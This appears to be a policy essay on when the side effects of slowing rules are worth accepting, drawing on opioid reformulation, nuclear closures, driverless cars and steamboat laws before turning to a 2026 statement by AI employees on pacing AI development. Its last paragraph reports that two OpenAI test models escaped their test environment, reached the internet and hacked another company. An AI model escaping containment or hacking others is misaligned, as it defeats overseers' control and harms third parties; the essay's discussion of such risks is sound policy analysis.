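Suppose a restriction makes 100 people give up a drug, and 30 of them switch to one that is four times as deadly. Deaths would rise even if the other 70 were now safe, because 30 × 4 is more than 100. In general, a restriction increases deaths if the share of people who switch, multiplied by how many times as deadly the substitute is, exceeds one. In the survey of OxyContin users, 70 percent of those who replaced it chose heroin. Even if the rest had come to no harm, heroin would have cancelled the benefit if it were only about 1.4 times as deadly as OxyContin.

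Substitution is most likely to defeat a restriction when people badly want the restricted thing, a substitute is easy to get, the substitute is more dangerous, and the rule does not cover it. All four conditions held when OxyContin was reformulated. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths accelerated most in states where both oxycodone and heroin use had already been high, meaning that demand was strong and a substitute was easy to get.

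The fentanyl shortage also affected people with a strong addiction, but few drugs on the street were deadlier than fentanyl, and an ingredient shortage affects every product made from those ingredients. Alpert and colleagues similarly suggest that restricting a drug and its substitutes together may work better than restricting the drug alone. They also favour treating addiction, which reduces demand for all of these drugs.

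AI developers and their customers want better systems badly enough to meet the condition about demand. We can't learn from drug markets whether less careful developers would replace the ones a rule slowed. But the evidence from those markets suggests that a rule covering one company or one kind of model would be easier to get around than a limit on something every developer needs.

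## What do nuclear power, driverless cars and steamboats show about rules on new technology?

Governments restricted nuclear reactors, driverless cars and steamboats while engineers were still improving them. These cases are closer to AI than roads or rented flats are, because a rule on a developing technology affects both how many people use the current version and how safe the next one is. Of the three, nuclear power has the best estimates of deaths caused by a slowdown.

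### What replaces a closed reactor?

When a reactor closes, other power stations make up most of the lost electricity. If they burn coal, people nearby and downwind breathe dirtier air, and some die early. Electricity also gets more expensive, so some households heat or cool their homes less. Researchers work out which plants ran more, how much pollution they added and how many people breathed it, then use long-term health studies to estimate how many deaths the extra pollution caused.

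Germany is a good test case because it closed reactors suddenly and for political reasons. In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Germany, which got about a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors, shut eight within months and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much each power plant would have produced with and without the closures.

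Nuclear plants produced 53 terawatt-hours a year less than they would have otherwise. Hard-coal plants made up 28.5 terawatt-hours of the shortfall, and imports and gas made up most of the rest. The extra pollution killed an estimated 1,100 people a year.

That estimate may be too high. Jarvis and colleagues found half as much damage from early deaths when they used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, although this method counted only people living within 20 km of a plant. They also lowered their estimate of the total cost, which includes climate damage and more expensive generation, from $12 billion a year in 2020 to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the version published in 2022. If deaths made up the same share of the cost as before, that implies roughly 300 to 800 deaths a year.

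Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that the effects lasted through 2019, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The effects should shrink as Germany burns less coal, because closing a reactor does much less harm if wind farms replace it.

### Would preventing a meltdown make up for it?

Closing reactors also prevents accidents, which are rare but extremely expensive. Analysts usually account for them by multiplying the cost of an accident by its yearly probability. Jarvis and colleagues use published estimates of about $3 per megawatt-hour for accident risk and waste storage, which puts the benefit of the German closures at $0.2 billion a year. Even at ten times that rate, the benefit would be only about $2 billion a year.

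The world has 441 working reactors. If each has run for about 40 years, that is nearly 18,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten German reactors would have such an accident about once every 900 years. One Japanese estimate puts the cost of Fukushima at $330 billion to $750 billion, so closing those ten reactors would avoid less than $1 billion a year in accident costs, on average.

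Two accidents are too few to estimate the accident rate precisely, but even if it were three times as high, closing the reactors would save less than the lowest estimate of what the closures cost. At the historical rate, the closures would save more than they cost only if an accident cost about four times the highest estimate for Fukushima, as a meltdown next to a big city might.

### Cold homes in Japan

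Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. It replaced their power mostly with imported fossil fuels, which cost more. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied how the higher prices affected death rates in 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014.

Each region had a single power company, and the government had to approve its prices. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose 38 percent in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, but only 14 percent in Okinawa, which had none. A 10 percent price increase cut household electricity use by about 3 percent. Most Japanese homes use electric heating, and very cold weather killed more people when prices were higher. Neidell and colleagues estimate 1,280 additional deaths in the 21 cities over four years, or over 4,500 if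 the rest of the country responded the same way.

Expensive oil also caused some of the price increase in those years. But the estimate leaves out deaths caused by pollution from the extra fossil fuels.

Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with the accident's own toll, which they put at 130 projected deaths from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation. But shutting the other reactors could only prevent future accidents. On the national estimate, the shutdown would have had to prevent about three more accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years to save lives on net. At the historical rate, Japan's 54 reactors had a 2 to 3 percent chance of even one such accident in that time. Earthquakes and tsunamis make Japan riskier than most countries, but surely not by enough to make up the difference.

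The government also asked people to save electricity. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that these campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy institute, reports their estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. EPIC calls these deaths heat-related, but only about 60 percent occurred in summer, according to eceee's *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies*.

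That is about seven times the number of yearly deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to higher prices. Both estimates could be right, since a campaign can persuade people to switch off an air conditioner they could still afford to run. If so, many of the deaths came from how the government handled the shortage. It could have told elderly people to keep their homes cool and asked offices and factories to save more electricity.

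### The reactors nobody built

The German and Japanese studies are about closing working reactors. Estimating the harm from not building reactors is much harder. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to do this for the decades after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

Makarin and colleagues compared how fast countries added nuclear plants before and after the Chernobyl accident. After it, each country added an average of 0.3 fewer plants a year. Across 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to 389 fewer plants, nearly all in democracies. Satellite data suggested that air pollution in the nearest city falls when a nuclear plant opens. From this, they calculate that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life, so the 389 plants would have saved 318 million.

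Makarin and colleagues warn against taking this number literally, and the German study suggests it is far too high. By the highest estimate, closing ten reactors in Germany caused about 1,100 deaths a year. If a typical plant has two reactors and each death costs ten years of life, a plant would save about 84,000 life-years over 38 years, a tenth of what Makarin and colleagues assume. Dirtier coal plants elsewhere could explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

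The number of missing plants is also doubtful, because it depends on the growth of the early decades continuing until 2024. The same kind of extrapolation gives Britain 40 more plants, although Britain had only 38 reactors in 1985. Still, even 5 percent of the total would be about 16 million years of life. Fewer new reactors surely meant more air pollution in countries that burned coal instead. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council study which found that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of early deaths a year.

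Because fear of accidents slowed the building of new reactors, democracies also kept their old ones running for longer. This left people living near more dangerous reactors. Makarin and colleagues cite estimates that newer designs have 3 to 60 core-damage accidents per 100 million reactor-years, compared with 1,000 for the older generation.

### How much of the slowdown was due to regulation?

Regulators made reactors slower and more expensive to build. In the United States, approval takes six to seven years, and regulators often add requirements when a plant is half finished, so builders have to redo work. Companies worldwide have abandoned 90 reactors during construction since the 1980s, 40 of them in America. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. China has recently built reactors for about $2 billion each in four to six years.

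The comparison with China shows that reactors can be much cheaper, but not that regulation accounts for the whole difference, because Chinese builders also pay lower wages and have more recent experience. Some of the regulation was worth having. After Chernobyl, countries installed faster shutdown systems, and global nuclear capacity kept growing, though more slowly, according to GZERO Media (2026).

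Demand also affects whether countries build reactors. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) cites a study by Fuhrmann, which found that economic development encourages countries to build them. A country whose economy and electricity use grow slowly has less reason to order a reactor, even if permits are quick to get.

The timing also suggests that Chernobyl didn't cause the whole slowdown. Reactors take so long to approve and build that those due to open in the late 1980s must have been ordered years before the 1986 accident. If openings fell immediately afterward, either work stopped on reactors already under construction or utilities had ordered too few beforehand, which can't have been a response to the accident. Chernobyl probably did contribute to the slowdown, though, because *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian,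 2023) found longer construction delays in democracies.

Nuclear power's competitors helped turn fear of it into policy. In the US Congress, donations from fossil-fuel companies increased after Chernobyl and became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches, but did not talk more about health in general. Makarin and colleagues take this as evidence that the fossil-fuel industry exploited the accident. Some of the donations may have gone to politicians who were turning against nuclear power anyway, but concern for safety alone does not easily explain the British pattern.

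Regulation, cost and demand are hard to separate because each affects the others. A stricter rule raises the cost, a higher cost reduces orders, and fewer orders leave builders with less practice, which raises the cost again. The estimated deaths from the slowdown therefore can't all be attributed to regulation. Germany's closures are different because the government plainly caused the loss of working reactors.

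### Is it better to release driverless cars early?

About 278,000 people died in American road accidents from 2018 to 2024. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that many of them would have lived if Congress had passed either of two driverless-car bills in 2017. The bills would have created a national framework for judging the cars' safety and overridden some state rules. Opponents warned that the public would become "crash test dummies", and both bills failed. Nine years later, only ten cities have authorised the cars.

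Frazier and Thierer admit that the bills would not have prevented all the deaths, but they don't estimate how many the bills would have prevented. That number depends on how much driving the cars would have done. If they had done 1 percent of it and been 80 percent safer than human drivers, they would have prevented about 320 of 40,000 road deaths a year. To save many thousands of people, companies would have had to build huge fleets of cars that worked well, and they could not have gained the technology in 2017 through a law alone.

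The argument for releasing driverless cars early gets stronger over a longer period. Suppose that human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and that driverless cars are 10 percent safer now and will be 80 percent safer in five years. Once they are on sale, their share of driving grows by 2 percentage points a year.

| Policy (invented figures) | Lives saved over 15 years |
|---|---:|
| Release now | 68,400 |
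| Wait five years | 35,200 |
| Release now, then a public backlash bans the cars from year 6 to year 10 | 10,800 |

In this example, releasing the cars now saves almost twice as many lives as waiting. Nearly all of the gain comes from already having a large fleet when the cars become good. In the first five years, the cars save only 1,200 people. Releasing them now would save more lives than waiting even if the first cars were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers.

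The third row is the best reason for caution. If an early disaster leads to a ban and the fleet has to start again from nothing, releasing the cars now is worse than waiting. In the example, releasing them now is still the better bet unless the chance of a ban is above about 58 percent. But the early cars' safety record affects that chance, and Chernobyl showed that an accident in one country can turn people in many others against a technology.

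Staged permits are a compromise that lets a company start with a few driverless cars in one city and expand as its record improves. This exposes fewer people to early mistakes and may protect public trust, while letting engineers learn from real traffic. But it leads to more deaths if officials keep the fleet small after the cars have proved safer than human drivers. We can't judge whether that has happened from the number of cities that allow the cars, because companies also expand slowly for their own reasons.

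It also takes a lot of driving to show that driverless cars prevent deaths. If human driving results in 11.3 deaths per billion miles, the rate the FAA used in its analysis of child seats, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without a death before we could be 95 percent confident that it was safer. Injuries are much more common, so they provide evidence sooner. But a car that avoids most minor collisions might not avoid the same share of fatal ones, which often involve high speeds. A fair comparison also needs human drivers on the same roads in the same weather. Frazier and Thierer write that driverless cars are already "far safer than human drivers", but they give no crash rates.

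### Exploding steamboats

Early American steamboats competed on speed, and their boilers often exploded. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle*, which held the speed record from Cincinnati to St. Louis, blew up at the same time and left about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July.

The law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) explains why the steamboat law was weak. It required owners to have their boats inspected but did not define a safe boiler. Local judges, who knew little about steam engines, appointed the inspectors. People who did understand the engines were often disqualified because they had money in the business. An owner could therefore meet a strict inspector in one port and a lenient one in the next.

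In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was wrecked on the Hudson River while racing another boat. It had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stricter law 33 days later. The law specified which materials boilermakers could use, limited boiler pressure, and required pilots and engineers to get licences. It also required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. The test reveals a weak boiler through a leak or crack, rather than through a failure on a voyage that can kill everyone nearby.

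In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,400 people aboard, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Over 1,700 died, the most in any US maritime disaster. The boat was grossly overloaded and had a badly patched boiler that broke the 1852 rules. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service with uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to limit passenger numbers. The Coast Guard does that work today.

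The steamboat evidence doesn't clearly show that weak rules failed and strong ones worked. The article claims that the 1852 law "undoubtedly" made steamboats safer, but it gives no yearly death tolls, and the book it cites for accidents after 1852 was published in 1846. Congress also acted just after shocking wrecks, so deaths might have fallen anyway, as they might have when the governor of Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a record year for road deaths. The *Sultana* doesn't prove that the 1852 law failed, either, because one overloaded boat is little evidence of how many others had sound boilers.

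The law probably helped, since it targeted known causes of explosions with a test that could detect a weak boiler. It also let the industry keep operating, and captains kept racing because Congress had regulated boilers but not racing.

### When a rule outlives the machine

British lawmakers had less success regulating steam on the roads. From 1865, a person carrying a red flag had to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle, which could go no faster than 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in town. Parliament was targeting traction engines of 12 to 14 tons, which had already caused fatal accidents on narrow lanes. Carriage operators and railway companies had also lobbied for the law, much as fossil-fuel interests later campaigned against nuclear power.

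By the 1880s and 1890s, inventors were building cars that weighed about a ton, but the law treated them like traction engines and required a pedestrian to walk ahead of them. That made a car hardly worth buying, and engineers in continental Europe and America made faster progress. The rule had been a crude but understandable response to traction engines, but it was absurd to apply it to cars.

A rule can also become too loose. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered AI models only if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a forecast that the cost of that much training would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. The bill would then no longer have covered an equally powerful model, just because training it had become cheaper. Anyone who writes a rule for a fast-changing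 technology needs to let someone update it, as Congress did when it gave steamboat inspectors the power to make safety rules.

The steamboat laws required owners to make specific fixes but let them keep sailing. Germany and Japan shut down working reactors and burned more coal, oil and gas instead. AI pacing would fall somewhere in between, because people could keep using existing systems while developers took longer to build new ones. After Chernobyl, keeping old reactors running while delaying new ones did harm, because the new ones were safer. Delaying new AI models could help or harm, because a new model may be better tested and more reliable than the last, but it may also be more capable and so able to do more damage if something goes wrong.

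## When are the side effects of a slowing rule judged worth accepting?

Almost every rule in the earlier cases had side effects, so rejecting every rule that has them would mean rejecting nearly all safety rules, including the good ones. Economists, lawyers and risk analysts have proposed several ways of deciding which side effects are acceptable. They disagree most when the odds of a disaster are unknown and its damage could not be undone.

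### Putting a price on both sides

Cost-benefit analysis treats side effects like any other cost. Suppose a rule costs $500 million and prevents 50 deaths. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, preventing those deaths is worth $710 million, so the rule passes. If the rule also pushes people towards a substitute that kills 20, it saves only 30 lives on net, worth $426 million, and it fails.

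The method is appealing because it bases the price of safety on people's own choices about risk. Agencies used to count only lost earnings and medical bills, which they called the "cost of death", so the death of a pensioner with no earnings would have counted for little more than the hospital bill. The Regulatory Review's *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020) explains that this figure was far below what people would pay to reduce their risks.

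But the price reflects only what people alive today would pay, as Broughel notes in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, so it leaves out anyone not yet born. It is also based on small risks and stops making sense for enormous ones. Multiplying $14.2 million by the population of the United States gives about $4,800 trillion, or roughly 150 years of the country's output. Nobody could pay that, so it can't be what Americans would pay to avoid extinction. The method also needs a probability for each outcome. Decades of crash records help estimate those probabilities for speed limits, but no such records exist for a disaster that has never happened.

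### Weighing one risk against another

Risk-risk analysis compares the danger a rule reduces with the dangers it creates, without putting a monetary value on either. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set it out in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, calling the reduced danger the target risk and the new ones countervailing risks. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Wiener compares regulators to doctors, who accept that treatments have side effects and try to manage them.

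By 1997, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, a net gain of 132 lives on a simple count. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults. Graham and Wiener recommend looking for a "risk-superior move", which reduces both risks at once. Putting children in the back seat was one such move, and designing airbags that adjust to the person in front of them was another.

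Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, explains that regulators miss such side effects because agencies have narrow missions and the people harmed often have no say. Regulators also can't trace every side effect, so Wiener suggests analyzing each one only as long as the likely improvement to the decision justifies the resources and delay involved.

A possible side effect can also become an excuse for not regulating. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, describes how many environmentalists came to think that risk analysis inhibited regulation. Carol Browner, who ran the EPA under President Clinton, removed risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of environmental groups. Their suspicion had some basis, since Wiener admits that some claims about countervailing risks are "no doubt exaggerated" and thinks risk regulation has almost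 surely done more good than harm overall. The remedy is to require the same standard of evidence for a side effect as for the harm the rule targets.

### Can a rule kill people just by being expensive?

In 1992 the White House budget office held up a workplace rule on air contaminants because its cost might cause more deaths than the rule prevented. The office reasoned that people with less money spend less on staying healthy. The claim caused an uproar, and Congress called two of the office's analysts to testify. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, agreed that richer people live longer but objected that nobody had shown money to be the cause.

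Good health also helps people earn money, so comparing rich and poor people exaggerates what money does for health. Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, avoided the problem with a formula:

cost that leads to one death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar that people spend on health

Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, used a value of $9.4 million per life and estimated that people spend about 10 cents of each extra dollar on health. If people buy safety until saving one more statistical life would cost them $9.4 million, then a $9.4 million cut in health spending causes one death. Health spending falls by that much when people lose about $94 million of income. Their full range of 7.6 to 12.5 cents implies one death for every $75 million to $123 million in costs. Using the current value of $14.2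 million per life would raise the midpoint of that range from about $99 million to about $150 million per death.

Few safety rules are that wasteful. Nine air-pollution rules that Broughel and Viscusi looked at cost between $200,000 and $24 million per life saved, on average estimates. Requiring safety seats for infants on aeroplanes is an exception. At the $1.3 billion per prevented death mentioned earlier, the expense would cause about 13 deaths for each infant saved, even if no family switched to driving. The estimate of 13 deaths is probably too high, because when parents pay for a seat that would otherwise be empty, most of the money is a gain for the airline rather than a loss to society.

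The size of the effect is very uncertain. In *The Cost-per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations*, Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999) put the figure at only $15 million per death, or roughly $25 million in 2015 prices, by assuming that poorer people also smoke more, drink more and take other risks. Broughel and Viscusi left these habits out because some of them increase with income. Direct evidence on income is also mixed. Deaths fell by 2 percent in American counties several years after a Native American casino opened, but a study of Swedish lottery winners found no effect on adult mortality.

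The formula also assumes that people spend their health money efficiently. Expansions of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, saved lives for less than $1 million each. If a rule's costs made people go without care that effective, the rule would cause far more deaths than the formula predicts. The method is most useful for catching rules that cost hundreds of millions of dollars per life saved, and it can't settle closer cases.

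### The case for precaution

Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a mild version, in which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Environmentalists went further in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially dangerous activity.

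The best defence of the precautionary principle is limited to what *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) calls ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. A gambler who loses everything can't win it back by playing well later. Small risks of ruin also add up, so someone who repeatedly takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin will more likely than not be ruined after about 7,000 tries. Waiting for evidence doesn't help, because the first clear evidence would be the ruin itself.

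Taleb and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis fails here. If ruin is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so a principle that forbids every risky step forbids both. The principle seems clear only because people look at some dangers and ignore others. They notice losses more than missed gains, and new risks more than familiar ones. Japan's response to Fukushima fits this description. Japan shut its reactors as a precaution against another meltdown, but higher electricity prices then led to deaths in cold weather.

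Limiting the principle to ruin answers much of this objection. If a technology could end civilisation and the worst result of banning it is slower growth, then precaution does point in one direction. Taleb and colleagues don't treat nuclear power as a ruin problem, because its possible harm is comparatively limited and better understood. (They do want severe limits on genetically modified crops, so a lot depends on who decides what counts as ruin.)

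But the objection applies again if the ban could also lead to ruin, for example by delaying a defence against a terrible pandemic. Both choices then risk infinite harm, and we can only choose by comparing probabilities, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary. The calculation about repeated risks also assumes that the danger stays the same each time. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total never reaches 2 percent.

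Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks and close attention to costs and benefits for everything else. That seems about right, provided regulators also check whether the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

### The case for letting people try things

Supporters of the opposite presumption would allow a new technology unless someone shows that it does harm. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes one version, which the policy analyst Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but would not require approval in advance.

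One reason for this view is that lawmakers can't know where a technology is going. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that they have to guess and then write the guess into law. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules, and can use them to keep out smaller competitors. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, wants evidence of both a problem and a workable solution before the government acts, and warns against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" regulation.

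Mistakes in law can also last. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) gives the example of a California rule on furniture flammability. Because California is such a large market, the rule became a national standard in practice, and manufacturers filled American homes with flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health became clear only later. Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most harms to the courts, because a judge can apply old principles of negligence when a machine injures someone, without predicting what the next machine will look like.

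Dealing with harm after it happens works well when the harm is limited and can be repaired. A company that sells a faulty lawnmower can compensate the victims and fix the next model. Nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Wiener generally favours learning from experience but makes an exception for such risks, because they happen too rarely to learn from and waiting for one would be too destructive.

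Technologies can also be harder to reverse than laws. The Welsh government let councils return streets to 30 mph within a year, and St. Paul began to loosen its rent cap less than a year after voters approved it. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory, however, may never go away. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new risks to whole systems may call for targeted, temporary laws, and Broughel accepts that existential risks may need more aggressive measures if the danger proves large enough. The dispute is therefore about how much evidence of a catastrophic danger should be enough to justify a rule.

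### What is it worth to wait?

*Option value* is the worth of waiting when a decision cannot be undone and waiting brings information. Suppose scientists engineer a mosquito to spread a gene that stops wild mosquitoes from carrying malaria. The mosquito has an 80 percent chance of being safe and saving 1,000 lives a decade, and a 20 percent chance of doing unforeseen damage that causes 3,000 deaths a decade. Nobody can recall it once it is in the wild.

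A government can release the mosquito now or test it in cages for ten years first. The table shows the expected number of lives saved over two decades.

| Choice (invented figures) | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---:|
| Release now | 80% × 2,000 − 20% × 6,000 | 400 |
| Wait ten years, learn whether it is safe | 80% × 1,000 | 800 |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then release | 80% × 1,000 − 20% × 3,000 | 200 |
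| Release now, if it could be recalled after ten years | 80% × 2,000 − 20% × 3,000 | 1,000 |

Waiting for test results before deciding whether to release the mosquito saves 800 lives on average, while releasing it now saves 400, so the option value of waiting is 400 lives. A simple cost-benefit test would still approve releasing it now, because that saves lives on average. Waiting is better only because the release is irreversible and the tests are informative. If either condition failed, releasing the mosquito at once would be better.

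If the caged tests never raise a false alarm, waiting is better as long as they would catch more than a third of dangerous mosquitoes. But some dangers might appear only in the wild, as thalidomide's appeared only once pregnant women took it. In that case, we could learn very little from ten years of caged tests.

### A model of gradual adoption

Option value is also the basis of the best-known economic argument for spreading a technology like AI slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, a disaster after which some sectors would be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots after finding that they harm learning.

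Two further assumptions in the model are that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capability, since a better tool does more harm when misused, and that each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

A sector should switch only when

yearly gain from switching > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being trapped

Here *μ* is the chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly chance that it strikes if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the paper's example these start at 20 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent. Multiplied together, they give a 0.5 percent chance of being trapped in the first year.

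In the safest sectors, the damage after a disaster would cancel what the new technology produces. A trapped sector would therefore lose the output of the old technology forever, which is worth 50 years of current output at the interest and growth rates in the example. Half a percent of 50 years is a quarter of a year's output. So at the start, even the safest sectors should switch only if the new technology is at least 25 percent more productive than the old one, but the two begin equally productive.

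The case for switching improves with time. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent, while the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster, the formula implies that the safest sectors should switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous, where the damage would be five times what they produce, after about 40.

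A technology that improves faster should take longer to adopt fully. If the gap is 1.8 points a year instead of 0.6, the safest sectors should start sooner, after about nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60. Full adoption should take longer partly because the potential damage also grows faster, and partly because more of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

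Without regulation, companies would switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that fills its site with disinformation, while the harm falls on everyone else. A tax equal to the expected harm to others would correct this, but it would have to differ by sector. A simpler alternative is to let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keep it out of the riskiest sectors until it has been around longer.

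Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. They got the 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. The forty-year figure is therefore an illustration of how slow the best path could be rather than a schedule.

An even more important assumption in the model is that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. If people learn mostly from use, as Peltzman assumed about medicines, some sectors should adopt the technology early as an experiment. But early use could make a disaster more likely, which would favour more delay. If regulators can prevent misuse directly, faster adoption may be best.

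The model is also about adopting a technology, whereas AI pacing would slow its development. In the model, the technology keeps improving while nobody uses it, so those who wait get a better product. Slower development would reduce that benefit. The model leaves out rival countries that could go ahead alone and patients who would die while waiting for a new treatment. It gives a good reason to keep AI out of the most dangerous uses at first, but much weaker support for slowing AI research in general.

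### Six conditions

The arguments and cases so far suggest that a slowing rule's side effects are easiest to accept when it meets these conditions:

1. The harm is real, and the thing restricted causes it. Where the harm would be ruin, a well-supported account of how it could happen has to stand in for a death toll.
2. People turn to something safer, or to something the rule also covers.
3. Someone uses the delay to learn about the danger or to build protection against it.
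4. The benefits lost are small beside the harm prevented.
5. The people who lose out have a voice in the decision or receive compensation. Otherwise officials will tend to overlook their losses.
6. Lawmakers can revise the rule if it goes wrong.

For the sixth condition, Dickinson and Frazier suggest a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless lawmakers renew it, and a compulsory review of its effects. They also suggest a sunrise clause, which delays a law until the government can enforce it. But frequent rule changes also do harm, because investors stop trusting the rules, as may have happened in St. Paul.

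The table scores the earlier cases. A question mark means the evidence is disputed or thin, and a dash means the rule did not delay a technology.

| Rule | Real harm, right target | Safer or covered substitutes | Delay put to use | Small lost benefits | Losers heard or paid | Easy to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limits | Yes | Yes? | – | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco's rent cap | Yes | No | – | No? | No | Partly |
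| Drug trials before sale | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Varies | No | Partly |
| Harder-to-crush OxyContin | Yes | No | – | Yes | No | No? |
| Germany's reactor closures | Partly | No | No | No | No? | No? |
| Limits on driverless cars | No? | No? | Partly | No? | No | Yes |
| The 1852 steamboat law | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes |

Some of the disputed scores could change the verdict. Lave believed that a low limit on interstates sent drivers to more dangerous roads, though later studies found little sign of this. Peltzman doubted that useless drugs had done enough harm to justify the 1962 law. The benefits lost by delaying a medicine depend on how deadly the disease is. A rule that slows driverless cars scores badly on the first two conditions if the cars are already safer than human drivers, as their supporters say, but much better if they are not.

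The scores can't simply be added up. The new OxyContin pill targeted a real harm and burdened patients little, yet substitution alone was enough to cancel its benefit. Substitution also caused most of the harm in Germany. But a rule can do well even if it ignores some of the people it hurts. Trials for new heart stents seem worth the delay, even though nobody compensates the patients who wait.

The conditions fit these cases partly because they were drawn from them, so they are more useful as a checklist for a new rule than as proof of why the old ones succeeded or failed. For AI pacing, even the entry in the first column would be uncertain. Someone who accepts the strong precautionary principle would see that uncertainty as a reason to act, someone who favours permissionless innovation would see it as a reason to wait, and a cost-benefit analyst would ask for a probability.

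## What would pacing AI development restrict, and who proposes it?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to control the speed of AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures by 29 July. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google's head of AI safety.

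According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems can do this research, each generation could help build the next one faster, and capabilities might outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them. A company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, and nobody can yet slow them all at once. The signatories therefore want an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

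ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the AI employees who signed the statement had urged the government to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the statement doesn't ask anyone to pause or slow down now. The text supports Stan, since it says only that society "may need the option to buy time". Some signatories would go further, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." But we can't tell from the signatures how many of the employees who want the option would use it today.

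OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company. Endorsing the statement required little of the companies, because it doesn't commit any of them to slowing down. Still, a company that wants to slow down but fears falling behind its rivals has good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone.

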